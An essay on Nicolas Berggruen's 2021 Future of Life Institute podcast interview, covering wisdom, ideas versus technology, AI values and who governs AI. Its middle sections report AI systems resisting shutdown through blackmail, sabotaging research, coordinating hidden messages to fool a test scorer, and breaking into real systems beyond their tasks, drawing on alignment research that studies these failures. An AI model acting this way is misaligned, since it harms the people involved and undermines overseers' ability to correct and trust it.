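# Nicolas Berggruen on the Future of Life Institute Podcast (2021): Wisdom, Power and Ownership in the Age of AI

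## The episode, its guest and what Berggruen means by wisdom

On 1 June 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technology, released a podcast episode in which the host, Lucas Perry, interviewed the investor and philanthropist Nicolas Berggruen. They talked for a little over an hour about whether people are wise enough to handle the technology they are building, especially artificial intelligence, and who should own the wealth it creates. The institute published the audio with a full transcript, titled *Nicolas Berggruen on the Dynamics of Power, Wisdom, and Ideas* (2021).

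The Future of Life Institute's *Nicolas Berggruen on the Dynamics of Power, Wisdom, and Ideas* opens with the race between technology's power and human wisdom (1:45), according to the timestamps in the show notes. The rest of the first twenty minutes covers the meaning of wisdom (5:19), the power of ideas (8:30) and why wisdom gets less investment and moves more slowly (11:06 and 15:39). The discussion then turns to AI, starting with technology that becomes an agent (20:51) and continuing with value alignment (24:28), the commercial and national race to build stronger systems (30:14) and whether Mark Zuckerberg still controls Facebook (34:37). Mental health and the examined life follow at 36:39, then the most important ideas for the century at 48:54. The longest segment, at ten minutes, covers concentrated wealth and universal basic capital, the proposal that everyone should own a share of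 the economy (52:46). The episode ends with hopes and fears for the future (1:03:07) and Berggruen's closing remarks (1:06:30).

Some of the episode's vocabulary comes from AI research. An agent is a system that acts towards a goal with little step-by-step direction, though Berggruen also applies the word to social networks and corporations. Value alignment means getting an AI system to act on the values and aims that people intend. Artificial general intelligence is AI that can match people across the whole range of intellectual work. In mid-2021 all of this was remote from most listeners' lives. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022, and Berggruen's main example of advanced AI was AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory that had beaten the best human players of the board game Go.

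### The race between power and wisdom

Perry first asked about a race between "the power of our technology" and people's wisdom in managing it, an idea the Institute often expresses in similar words. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who helped found the Institute in 2014, explained the reasoning in an Edge.org essay, *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up*. Tegmark (2016) argued that technological power compounds because each breakthrough supplies tools for the next, while wisdom has mostly come from mistakes. People invented fire extinguishers after fire, for example, and seat belts after cars. He considered that delay tolerable as long as wisdom could catch up. With nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and strong AI, however, the first mistake may leave no chance to learn from it, so he argued that wisdom has to come beforehand.

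Tegmark also explained the lag, using an idea from Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. Incentives push people into a bad Nash equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing course alone, although everybody would do better by changing together. One of Tegmark's examples is overfishing, where a crew can understand that the stock is collapsing and still have every reason to keep fishing.

It is hard to say who first described the matter as a race, and Perry's credit to "Max Tegmark and others" is probably as exact as anyone can be. Tegmark (2015) wrote in *Let's Get Prepared!* that technology's power "must be matched by our wisdom in using it", which is the same idea without the image of a race. Earlier that year, Stephen Hawking told the Zeitgeist conference in London that the future is "a race between the growing power of technology" and the wisdom of those who use it, as CIO's *Zeitgesit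 2015* (2015) reported.

That credit comes from an earlier interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Stephen Batchelor on Awakening, Embracing Existential Risk, and Secular Buddhism* (2020), in which Perry asked Batchelor, a former monk, whether it would be better to make the wise more powerful or the powerful more wise. Early in 2021 Perry talked to John Prendergast, who had taught psychology at the California Institute of Integral Studies, about states of mind in which the boundary between self and world falls away. The Future of Life Institute released that conversation as *John Prendergast on Non-dual Awareness and Wisdom for the 21st Century*. Its show notes label it a special release and "not an FLI Podcast", on a direction that Perry felt mattered for AI alignment. So Perry had been exploring the wisdom side of the race for some time when Berggruen came on.

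### The guest

Berggruen founded Berggruen Holdings, a private investment company, in 1984 and is its president. In 2010 he and the journalist Nathan Gardels founded the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles that now also has centres in Beijing and Venice and works on governance, economics, technology and philosophy. Its best-known activity is the Berggruen Prize for Philosophy and Culture, worth a million dollars. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor won the first, in 2016, and Thomas Nagel won in 2026. Berggruen and Gardels have written two books on how to govern, *Intelligent Governance for the 21st Century* (2012) and *Renovating Democracy* (2019). Berggruen argues in the episode that societies put too little into thinking, and the institute and its prize are a large private investment in it.

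The host and guest already moved in the same circles. Perry mentions that Berggruen attended Beneficial AI 2017, the Future of Life Institute's conference at Asilomar in California. The conference brought AI researchers together with economists, lawyers and philosophers, and produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) names Berggruen in the group photograph and lists Perry among the local organisers. Tegmark has a profile, *Max Tegmark*, on the website of Berggruen's think tank, the Berggruen Institute. The interview is friendly, and Perry's questions more often invite Berggruen to expand on his views than challenge them.

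### Understanding and projection

When Perry asked what wisdom is, Berggruen answered that it is "understanding and projection together", according to the Future of Life Institute transcript. By projection he meant taking a question one has understood into the real world and finding out what one can do with it. He also called wisdom a combination of thinking and imagination with application. By this definition, neither a scholar who understands a danger but never acts on it nor a minister who acts without understanding would be fully wise.

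Perry asked Berggruen to expand on the second half. Berggruen replied that people have an inner life with themselves and an outer life with the world, and that the two may or may not match. Cultures disagree about how far people should carry their inner life into the outer one. Some treat thoughts and imagination as private and think they should stay so, while others expect people to act them out. Some philosophers hold that you are what you do.

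Berggruen thought wisdom also has an ethical part. His reasoning started from the question of why humans should need wisdom when plants and animals apparently do not. Humans have thoughts, know that they have them, and act. They need wisdom when they act on their thoughts, and a code of conduct becomes relevant at the same point. The definition does need an ethical part, because a swindler who understands lonely people and skilfully applies that understanding meets its other two requirements. Berggruen immediately added that the ethical part depends on culture. He said it will look different to someone in America in 2021, to someone elsewhere two thousand years ago, and to people today in Shanghai or Nairobi.

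The definition usefully separates two kinds of failure that Tegmark's essay groups together under "wisdom". The fishing crew has the understanding but needs a treaty to apply it, and more philosophy would do little to help. In Berggruen's account, the founders of the social networks applied an idea to the whole world before anyone understood what it would do, and more philosophy might have helped them.

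### The examined life

Later in the interview, Perry asked about living an examined life, in the Greek sense. The phrase goes back to Socrates, who held that a life without self-examination is not worth living. Berggruen answered that humans have the advantage of being able to look at themselves and change, and he described his own life as "a journey of becoming". Few people could do this in Socrates' day, but many can now because lives are longer and leave more time for it.

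Perry then asked for examples of the wisest people in history, and Berggruen gave a fictional one, the hero of Hermann Hesse's novel *Siddhartha*, which is still his favourite book. Siddhartha, a Brahmin's son in ancient India, becomes a wandering ascetic, then a rich merchant and a lover, and finally a ferryman. Berggruen reads these as several lives within one, all of them very imperfect, with the later ones not necessarily better than the earlier ones. In his view, even the ending, in which Siddhartha becomes one with the world, is "actually not the answer". He told Perry that there is no model life and that he could not point to a real person who had led one.

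Berggruen even allowed that people who never question themselves may live the best lives of all, or may miss most of what a life could hold. This weakens the case that self-examination benefits the person who does it, which leaves its effect on other people. Berggruen gave that effect as one reason self-examination matters more in this century than before, because anyone who joins a social network or records a podcast now influences a great many others.

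The interview's only evidence on whether self-examination makes people wiser is Berggruen's account of his own life. In the 2020 Future of Life Institute interview, Batchelor told Perry that after 45 years of full-time involvement in Buddhism, his consciousness seemed much the same at many levels. He still had anxieties and low moods and could behave selfishly, but he had gained more clarity and humility about his limits. If that is what decades of practice bring, self-examination is unlikely to make people wiser as fast as technology grows more powerful, since Tegmark says its power keeps doubling. Still, it would be valuable for the head of an AI company to see their own limits clearly.

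### Psychic epidemics

Perry had opened the episode by reading a passage in which the Swiss psychiatrist Carl Jung calls man "man's greatest danger to man" because people have no adequate protection against "psychic epidemics". By these Jung meant crazes that take hold of whole groups, and he considered them more harmful than any natural catastrophe. In a passage reprinted in the Jungian Center's *Soul Protection in a Time of Psychic Epidemics*, he calls such movements "exceedingly contagious" and says they may lead to revolution or war, since a person caught up in one is no longer the same person.

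About thirty-five minutes in, Perry came back to this. He said half of America was angry with Facebook for removing the president, and the other half was angry with it for letting false news and Russian advertising through. He asked whether there might be some antivirus for the human mind.

Berggruen took this as a question about mental health, which he considered essential because people live in their minds. He saw the crusades and the wars of religion as earlier cases of the same affliction, and said the difference today is that the weapons are stronger. The means of treatment are growing too. Anyone can use the old method of spending time thinking through what makes sense and what is moral. Drugs already alter mental states, and Berggruen expected implants, "maybe editing", and perhaps one day a mental union with AI systems. He did not promise that any of this would happen, or that there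 would be a pill.

This doesn't address Perry's worry about collectively bad ideas, because a person can be calm, rested and content and still believe something disastrous. Jung's own remedies, as the Jungian Center presents them, are to know oneself, look for one's enemies' faults in oneself and keep out of crowds, which is much closer to Berggruen's examined life than to his implants. With an implant that changes moods, somebody also has to decide which mood is right, and if millions of people had the same device, it could spread a craze as easily as stop one. Berggruen saw at least part of this difficulty. After saying that people might change their mental state for the better, he asked "what is better?" and said that this led back to the question of wisdom.

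### By what standard does wisdom lag?

This also matters for the race between power and wisdom, because saying that wisdom is behind requires a way to compare the two. Power is fairly easy to measure, by the yield of a bomb or a program's record at Go. Wisdom, in Berggruen's sense, has an ethical part that changes with time and place, so a decision that looks reckless in one city may look wise in another. If no standard applies across cultures, the claim that wisdom lags could simply reflect one culture's disapproval of the others.

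Berggruen explains the lag by saying that ideas evolve slowly because humans are "still analog", but this does not answer the objection. Slow change is a problem only for ideas that ought to change. As Perry remarked, some ideas that are thousands of years old may be timeless, and the rule against murder does not need to change as computer chips improve.

He could have given a better reply by drawing on something he said earlier. In the Future of Life Institute transcript, he complains of a "disconnect" between the effort that goes into developing technologies and the effort that goes into understanding what they might do. People can compare those efforts without agreeing about final values. An official in Beijing and an engineer in California may want different things from a social network, but each has failed by their own standards if nobody asked beforehand what it would do to politics.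 Berggruen makes much the same point about social networks, saying that the idea was to give everyone a voice, that few people thought through the consequences, and that political institutions are only now catching up.

The weakness of this reply is that effort does not guarantee success, and a thousand people paid to think ahead may foresee less than one observant engineer. Berggruen also gave no figures for either kind of effort, and said only that he did not know whether people invest enough attention and resources in the second kind.

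Near the end of the interview, Berggruen begins another reply by asking what the "minimums" should be: for individuals, in money, power, voice and protection, and for countries, in cooperation on planetary problems. Cultures that will never agree on the best life might agree on a minimum for everyone, and one could then say that wisdom lags wherever technology pushes people below it. Tegmark's essay sets a much lower minimum, because humanity loses the race if it goes extinct, which almost every culture would count as losing. But most of what troubles Berggruen, from unhappy minds to concentrated wealth, could continue even if humanity survives, so he needs the higher minimum. He never says how much voice or protection would be enough, or who would decide.

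A society can underinvest in thinking even if it has not settled what a good life is, so the reply from effort is the stronger of the two, and it is the one that fits Berggruen's parting advice to Perry. He said that people "have to invest in wisdom" and that this means investing in their thinking about the machines.

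## How ideas steer technology, and what changes when technology acts for itself

Berggruen calls for investment in wisdom because he believes ideas have shaped people more than their tools have. In the Future of Life Institute transcript, he argues that people in the West still live by what Greek thinkers and the founders of religions worked out two or three thousand years ago, and that people in Asia follow teachers who are about as ancient. Technology has changed enormously since then, lengthening lives and altering how people spend them, but in his view people still treat each other and use their tools much as the old thinking taught them to. He concludes that ideas are the stronger force and that technology supports them. Technology therefore needs a philosophy, because people will use a powerful new tool according to the ideas they already hold.

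Berggruen (2018) had already made the same case in *Bonding with Your Algorithm*, an essay for Edge.org. He wrote that Rousseau, Nietzsche and Marx had probably influenced people's lives more than anyone else, and that important ideas often take generations to catch on. In the interview, he told Perry that technologies do not change how people think, behave and feel, "at least not yet", but that some may one day transform human nature or help to create a different species.

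The age of an idea is weak evidence of its power. Most of what people thought three thousand years ago has been lost, and what survived did so largely because somebody wrote it down, which required a technology. Some of the ideas people live by are also recent. Berggruen's 2018 essay counts the equality of men and women among the "fairly fresh" ones, and contraception and the washing machine arguably helped that idea succeed.

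Berggruen also agreed with Perry that technology without the right ideas is an orphan and that ideas without the right technology are ineffectual. If each needs the other, asking which is more powerful is a bit like asking whether a field's area comes from its length or its width. But one can use Berggruen's own example, Martin Luther and the printing press, to ask what happens when the idea stays the same and the technology varies from place to place.

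### Luther and the press

Berggruen told Perry that Luther had the idea and the press helped it spread. To see how much the press helped, the economist Rubin (2012), in *Printing and Protestants*, collected data on whether cities across Central and Western Europe had a press by 1500 and whether they were Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600.

Rubin found that cities with a press were 9.4 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1560 and 11 points more likely by 1600. These estimates allow for a city's size, political status, bishop, university, trade links and distance from the reformers' bases in Wittenberg and Zürich. Without those adjustments, cities with a press were less likely to become Protestant, but that comparison is misleading because printers settled where they had customers. They chose large towns, university towns and places near bishops, and the Church was one of their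 best early clients. Rubin found no reliable effect for 1530, which is awkward, since the press should have mattered most when Luther's message was new.

Rubin suspected that literacy was hiding the effect. Literate towns attracted printers, but many of their readers were churchmen with little reason to welcome Luther, and he had no data on how many people in each town could read before printing. He therefore used what economists call an instrument, something that affects the outcome only through the cause under study. His instrument was a city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg built the first European press. Early printers were mostly Gutenberg's apprentices or partners, and they kept the alloys for casting type secret, so printing spread from Mainz roughly in rings. Rubin used distance and the other facts about each city to predict whether it would have a press, then used that prediction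 instead of the actual presses to explain the city's religion.

By this method, a press made a city 52.1 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1530, 43.6 points in 1560 and 28.7 points in 1600. The journal version, *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2014), reports an effect of at least 29 points by 1600.

These figures are reliable only if being near Mainz did not push a city towards Luther in some other way. Rubin found that distance from Mainz did not predict a city's political status, whether it had a bishop, or its growth. Still, the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. The estimate for 1530 goes from no reliable effect to 52 points, which is a very big jump. When he tried another statistical method, the results were weaker and the estimate for 1600 became negative, though not significantly so.

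Most of the evidence also comes from the Holy Roman Empire, because countries such as Spain and Italy had no Protestant cities to compare with Catholic ones. Pettegree and Hall, in *Reformation and the Book*, agree that print was crucial to Luther's early success in Germany but doubt that the German pattern holds elsewhere.

Even a much smaller effect than Rubin's would be a problem for Berggruen's ranking. Luther's arguments were the same in every town, but whether a town adopted them depended partly on whether it had a printing press. Few things matter more than religion to how people think and behave, so a technology helped determine which ideas they lived by. In Berggruen's favour, the Reformation also needed somebody with something new to say. Presses had been running for over sixty years before Luther's protest of 1517, printing mainly Latin religious books, and no Reformation had followed.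 The press could also serve either side, and printers had been just as willing to produce indulgences for the Church.

### What "living organism" can mean

Berggruen thinks some technology is losing this indifference. He told Perry that a weapon is inert until somebody picks it up, but that AIs and robots are beginning to have lives of their own and social networks are already "living organisms". The phrase combines three claims: that nobody foresaw what the technology would do, that nobody can in practice switch it off, and that it pursues aims of its own. A technology can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others, as Facebook does.

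Unforeseen effects like Facebook's don't make a technology an organism, since the printing press had them too. Asked whether Mark Zuckerberg had lost control of Facebook, Berggruen answered "yes and no". Zuckerberg was still the boss, but Berggruen doubted that Zuckerberg or anyone else had known how far the company would reach. Luther at first circulated his theses privately, but printed editions soon appeared in Leipzig, Nuremberg and Basel.

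Berggruen said that networks could "absolutely" be unplugged but very probably won't be, and that another would replace any that disappeared. He also thought the users might be more powerful than Zuckerberg. This is a fair description, but it is people who keep the network running, because its users want it, its shareholders profit from it, and competitors are waiting to take its place. Tegmark's fishing crews are in the same trap, where stopping alone achieves nothing. Governments can still intervene, and Berggruen pointed out that China, Russia and Turkey had made a real effort to control their networks. A company that can remove a president from its platform also still has control over it.

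The comparison with a living thing fails on the last point, having aims of its own. The software that ranks posts works towards a target, roughly how strongly people will react to them, but Facebook's engineers chose that target and can change it. Berggruen acknowledged that such changes happen "all the time". The system may pursue its target in ways nobody intended, which is a serious fault, but the people who run it can fix it if they want to.

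The distinction matters because each problem has a different remedy. Thinking further ahead helps with unforeseen effects. Law and coordination help when everyone would lose too much by stopping. If a machine had aims of its own, someone would have to change the machine.

### Corporations, and why a machine might resist being switched off

Berggruen said that corporations want to grow and survive, and that money is only their fuel, "the equivalent of energy or blood or water". He was responding to Perry's remark that people liken corporations to organisms that live to accumulate capital. He expected strong AIs to want to grow and live as well. He said culture had tamed corporations over time, so that no company today could use slaves as the East India Company did, and he thought it would influence AI agents in the same way. But he thought AIs could become much more powerful than companies,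 because they might have access to vast amounts of data and be able to transform themselves.

The comparison between companies and AI agents is weaker than it looks. Owners often sell or close a company when that pays better than keeping it going, so survival is not always their goal. Long-lived companies do seem to be run for survival, but that is partly because the companies that closed are no longer around to compare them with. Culture also influences a company through its staff, who can refuse an order, leak a document or resign. An AI agent has no staff inside it, so culture has to influence it through its training or the rules around it.

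AI researchers have a better argument for Berggruen's conclusion, known as instrumental convergence. Steve Omohundro set it out in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). A system that plans well is more likely to reach almost any goal if it keeps running, has more money and computing power, and does not let anyone change the goal. A good enough planner will therefore tend to seek these things even if nobody asked it to and it places no value on its own existence. In this argument, survival is a means to the system's goal, whereas Berggruen describes it as an end in itself. The difference matters in practice because a system that protects itself only to complete a task may stop doing so if its task or instructions change.

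In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow challenged how much follows from this. Gallow used decision theory to ask what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were picked at random. Such an agent would favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and keep more options open later. Gallow found no general tendency to pursue the other goals on Bostrom's list, including survival and resources, and concluded that the argument gives only weak support to predictions of catastrophe. But developers train AI systems on human writing and then on tasks, rather than picking their desires at random, so it makes sense to look at what trained systems do.

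*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a test that seems to show the argument at work. The model plays an AI at a fictional company, and its goal is to serve American interests. It reads in the company's email that an executive called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models that chose blackmail often reasoned that "being decommissioned would permanently end that capability", meaning the ability to serve those interests. This reasoning closely fits the idea of survival as a means to a goal.

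Kutasov and colleagues think instead that the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as an AI in such a story would, a role it learned largely from science fiction. In a related test, where the model was tempted to sabotage research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The name should not matter if the model is only calculating how to reach a goal. If they are right, Berggruen's thesis also holds in a case he did not consider, because old human ideas about machines would be steering the machine.

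### What OpenAI's agents were after

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to leave each other messages, and hundreds of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor into OpenAI to find out why. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

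The agents worked together on ways to fool the automatic scorer into giving them a passing score. The attack seems to have been aimed more at learning how the scorer worked than at stealing the answers. The agents recognised that this was outside their assigned task but joined in anyway. Some took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own task, because the results would help the others.

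So the people who designed the test set the goal, and the agents worked out how to pursue it. This supports a modest version of instrumental convergence, since information, access and allies are useful for almost any goal, but it does not support Berggruen's picture of creatures that want to live and grow. An agent that risks its own success for the group does not look much like a corporation fighting for survival. The agents kept going for days, but the activity died down after many of their runs ended, so they did not have Facebook's permanence. METR had a huge amount of material to review and left much of the analysis to AI agents that it calls often unreliable, so it may have missed some motives.

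Anthropic reached a similar diagnosis of its own incidents that summer, in which Claude models being tested without their cybersecurity safeguards broke into real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames weak operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm "in pursuit of a narrow task". The incidents suggest that a machine can be dangerous even when it is pursuing someone else's aim.

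### Machines that find ideas

AlphaGo shows that a machine can also be inventive without having goals beyond its task. Berggruen cited it for finding moves and strategies that people had not thought of in thousands of years of play. He saw this as a possible "window into the future", in which machines enter areas of thought that humans do not see, perhaps with senses that humans lack. Yet AlphaGo's only objective was to win at Go, and nothing in the game rewards a program for staying switched on.

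People can also learn from what machines discover. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a related program that had taught itself chess, and showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four then did better on new positions involving the same concepts. The sample is tiny, but grandmasters already know more about chess than almost anyone.

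Machines have also produced new ideas well beyond board games. In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (2022), Fawzi, Balog and colleagues at DeepMind adapted AlphaZero into AlphaTensor, a program that looks for quicker ways of multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers on which much computing depends. For four-by-four grids, in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, AlphaTensor found a method that takes 47 multiplications, compared with 49 for the best earlier method, which dates from 1969. Berggruen's ranking of ideas above technology rests on the assumption that ideas come from people, which is no longer always true.

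### Investing in "the souls of the machines"

Berggruen ended the interview by saying that people need to invest in "the souls of the machines" and that "those souls are our own souls". In his 2018 essay, he described AIs as humanity's children and wrote that people should make sure AIs see them as parents, with something like the Asian duty of filial piety. Neither the interview nor the essay explains how to do this. AI companies have since tried to train values into their models, so there is some evidence on whether it can be done, leaving aside whose values they should be.

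Kutasov and colleagues first generated about 10,000 examples of an AI declining an unethical way to reach its goal, in situations like those in their test, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. They then measured how often the model still blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime. The rate fell only from 22% to 15%. When they produced examples in which the AI also discussed its values and explained its choice, the rate fell to about 3%. The AI behaved equally well in both sets of examples, so most of the improvement came from the reasons it gave.

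Their best training material was quite unlike the test. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice, in line with the constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Training on this material brought the rate down to about 1%, using about a twenty-eighth as much text as their largest set of test-like examples. It also helped more than the test-like examples on a broader check of the model's behaviour. The most important step in preparing the material was having Claude reread each answer beside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrite it to fit. When the researchers left that step out, the rate was 19%.

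The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well, most of which had nothing to do with blackmail. With a large enough set of these texts, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through later training. This is close to what Berggruen had in mind, since the models' picture of how an AI behaves came from human culture, and the researchers improved it by adding to that culture.

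Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes a small model trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, and another trained on documents about AIs that choose badly. Both then went through ordinary training in reasoning. The good examples helped on questions close to the documents, but on realistic tasks for agents, neither model differed meaningfully from one trained without such documents. In conversation both did somewhat better than that model, which suggests that training on any documents about the subject may help as much as training on examples of good behaviour. The OpenAI team used a narrower kind of document and no safety training afterwards, so the two sets of results do not flatly contradict each other. They do suggest that the choice of material and the later training matter a great deal.

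Anthropic's success in its own tests did not settle the matter either. It had applied these methods to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, but Kutasov and colleagues warned that they could not rule out harmful behaviour in situations they had not tested. They also found that a model could answer differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe, a sign that it had not fully taken on the character. That August the UK AI Security Institute reported that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test.

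In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a December 2026 post on Anthropic's research plans, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement is broader and more pessimistic than the one made inside the same company in May. Lindsey also wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers can therefore learn less about a model's values by reading what it writes, and Lindsey's team is working on ways to examine its internal activity.

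## Who could govern powerful AI

Even if AI companies learn to train values into their models reliably, someone has to choose those values and deal with anyone who ignores them. Berggruen considered several candidates for this role and thought none of them was ready. When Perry asked how to keep companies and countries from taking shortcuts in the race for stronger systems, Berggruen doubted that there were many real-world solutions, or that anyone was applying them except through self-discipline.

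That self-discipline would have to come from the technologists. In the Future of Life Institute transcript, Berggruen calls those he has met well-intended but naive. They assume their work will be good for humanity without knowing how far it will go or whose hands it will end up in. Many also believe that technology is freedom, so they have a principled reason as well as a commercial one to keep away from government. Naivety is only part of the problem, because even a clear-sighted head of an AI company would face the same trap as Tegmark's fishing crews.

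Berggruen said Western governments were "way, way behind" the technology, and cited the hearings in Washington as an example of how uninformed they were. He thought China's government was probably closer to its developers and had a better idea of what they were making, though he called this speculation. He also expected China's government to be more interested in using the technology. A government that studies AI to use it may understand the dangers to itself much better than the dangers to its citizens.

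Voters could change the rules but, in Berggruen's view, do not, and countries had just failed to act together in the pandemic. He suggested that technologists, policymakers and philosophers from Silicon Valley, Europe, India, China and Africa think the matter through together. He wanted them to question the technology, not stop it. That would produce a better discussion, but it leaves open who makes the decision.

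### "Beneficial to whom?"

Berggruen had a more basic difficulty with the phrase "beneficial AI" because people disagree about what is beneficial and whether only humans should benefit. He imagined two technologists on opposite sides of the world building equally powerful AI with different ideas of the good. He asked which of them was right and answered that both were right and both were wrong, "but they're both right to start with". He expected both systems to exist and perhaps compete.

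The most sensible reading of Berggruen's answer is that each technologist is right to build for the values of their own society but wrong to think those values hold for everyone. This works as long as each system is used only in the society it was built for. But suppose one laboratory's system will discuss any political question, while the other's refuses some to keep social peace. If people in both countries can use both systems, one society's choice undoes the other's. Berggruen's answer doesn't settle that case or disagreements within a country, where a single laboratory may be choosing for hundreds of millions of people who never agreed with each other.

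Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that the task in aligning AI is to find principles that people with different moralities could all accept as fair, and that nobody needs to discover the true morality before building AI. He discussed three ways of looking for such principles.

One approach is to look for values that different traditions already share, each for its own reasons. Human rights are the most likely example. A second approach uses John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles without knowing what position they will hold in society. They would probably want AI to be safe and under human control, and would worry about it making the worst-off poorer. The third is to combine people's actual views, by voting or by discussion.

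The first method would immediately rule out some things for the two laboratories, since hardly any tradition approves of helping someone start a plague. It would not settle their dispute about political questions. The veil of ignorance might, because people who didn't know whether they would be dissidents would be reluctant to let a government decide what an AI may discuss. But a critic in Beijing could fairly object that the veil comes from Western liberal philosophy. Voting avoids this objection but raises other problems, such as whether to count people or countries. Gabriel's proposal still improves on "both right and both wrong", because it gives the two technologists something to argue about besides their values, but it doesn't give anyone the power to make them follow the result.

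### Did China remove its technology bosses?

Berggruen thought China had shown such power. He told Perry it was ironic that voters in democracies could make big changes but didn't, while the changes had happened in autocracies, where voters have no power. He said the heads of Google, Facebook and Amazon "haven't been disturbed", whereas Jack Ma "was removed" at Alibaba and a big transition seemed to be under way at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. He added that he was not saying this was good.

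The remark about Ma is wrong as it stands. Ma announced his departure as Alibaba's chairman on his 54th birthday, 10 September 2018, as Bach (2018) reported in *Who Is Alibaba's New Chairman, Daniel Zhang?*, and gave a year's notice. His letter, which appears in KrASIA's *Alibaba Group appoints Daniel Zhang to succeed as chairman*, named the company's chief executive, Daniel Zhang, as his successor. Zhang took over on the promised day, according to Wang (2019) in *Jack Ma Hands Crown to Heir as Alibaba Business Legend Steps Down*. The handover came more than a year before Ma's public clash with the Chinese authorities.

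That clash is a good example of state power, but Berggruen named the wrong company. It concerned Ant Group, the financial company that Ma controlled. DW reported in *Shanghai stock exchange suspends record-breaking Ant IPO* (2020) that Ant expected to raise $35 billion in the biggest stock market debut ever. Late in October 2020 Ma criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Regulators then summoned Ma and Ant's two top executives for an interview, and on 3 November, two days before trading was due to start, the exchange suspended the listing. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) cites that interview and a change in the rules for financial technology as reasons Ant might no longer qualify.

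The ByteDance case is harder to judge. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, announced on 19 May 2021, less than two weeks before the episode came out, that he would step down as chief executive by the end of the year. In *A Letter From Yiming*, Zhang (2021) told staff that he lacked some of the skills of an ideal manager, preferred reading and daydreaming to being with people, and was struggling to keep up with machine learning. He chose Liang Rubo, a co-founder and old friend, to replace him. DW linked the timing to increased pressure on the company. Both explanations may be true, and a founder under pressure from Beijing would be unlikely to say so in a letter to employees.

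American founders were leaving too. Larry Page and Sergey Brin gave up running Google's parent company in December 2019, and Jeff Bezos announced in February 2021 that he would step down as Amazon's chief executive. These departures don't show that Washington controls technology companies, so a founder's resignation is weak evidence that Beijing controls Chinese ones. The US federal government had also acted against technology companies, bringing monopoly cases against Google and Facebook by the end of 2020.

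Later events support Berggruen's contrast better than his own examples do. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023. Co-founders still led Alibaba itself, which named Joseph Tsai chairman and Eddie Wu chief executive that year. In February 2025 Ma was back in the front row at a meeting between Xi Jinping and business leaders. The American cases took years. A judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in search, but declined a year later to make it sell its Chrome browser. In November 2025 another judge rejected the government's case against Facebook's parent, Meta.

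China can clearly act faster, but that doesn't mean it acts more wisely. The government can use the same power to stop a risky listing or to punish a critic, and in Ma's case it is difficult to tell which it was doing. Since August 2023, China has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so the government has decided on everyone's behalf whom those services should benefit.

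### The middle way, and who gets to design it

Berggruen had been comparing the two systems for about a decade. In *Intelligent Governance for the 21st Century* (2012), he and Gardels argued that populism and short-term thinking had left Western democracies stuck. They thought China promoted capable officials who could plan far ahead, but that its system lacked the legitimacy of popular consent. They wanted each side to borrow from the other, and proposed a government that would combine elections with selection by merit. The remark about Ma closely fits their view that China's government can act without answering to voters, while elected governments in the West don't act.

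*Renovating Democracy*, their 2019 book, is about how to give citizens more of a say without encouraging populism, and how to share the gains from technology when jobs are no longer secure. In a 2019 interview with Berggruen, carried by ScheerPost, the journalist Robert Scheer praised the book's programme and its account of China but said it gave no effective role to popular movements. He argued that Roosevelt's New Deal, civil rights and the living wage had all come from pressure from below, while well-mannered, well-educated people had sold financial products they did not understand and had lied about the war in Iraq. He asked why anyone should trust the same class to redesign democracy.

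Berggruen conceded that the old elites had perhaps grown tired, and he accepted Scheer's suggestion of "corrupted". He said new ideas would often come from below and probably not from the people who had led so far. But he said every society needs leadership, which would mean "new elites of some kind", and he described populism as a symptom of discontent that can become dangerous. He pointed to France, where Emmanuel Macron had won an election promising change and then faced twenty Saturdays of protest when he began to make it.

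This answer addresses where ideas come from, but Scheer had asked mainly about the force that "pushes it over the finish line" when the people with power would lose by the change. An institute can welcome a trade unionist's idea and still have no way to overcome opposition from Google's owners. The French example also counts both for and against this answer, since the protesters were themselves people from below with a view about the proposed change.

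### How much influence voters have

Scheer's case depends on ordinary people being able to influence governments. Two years later, Berggruen told Perry that American voters had "pretty much no influence" over the technology companies, and that politicians consult voters now and then without really hearing them.

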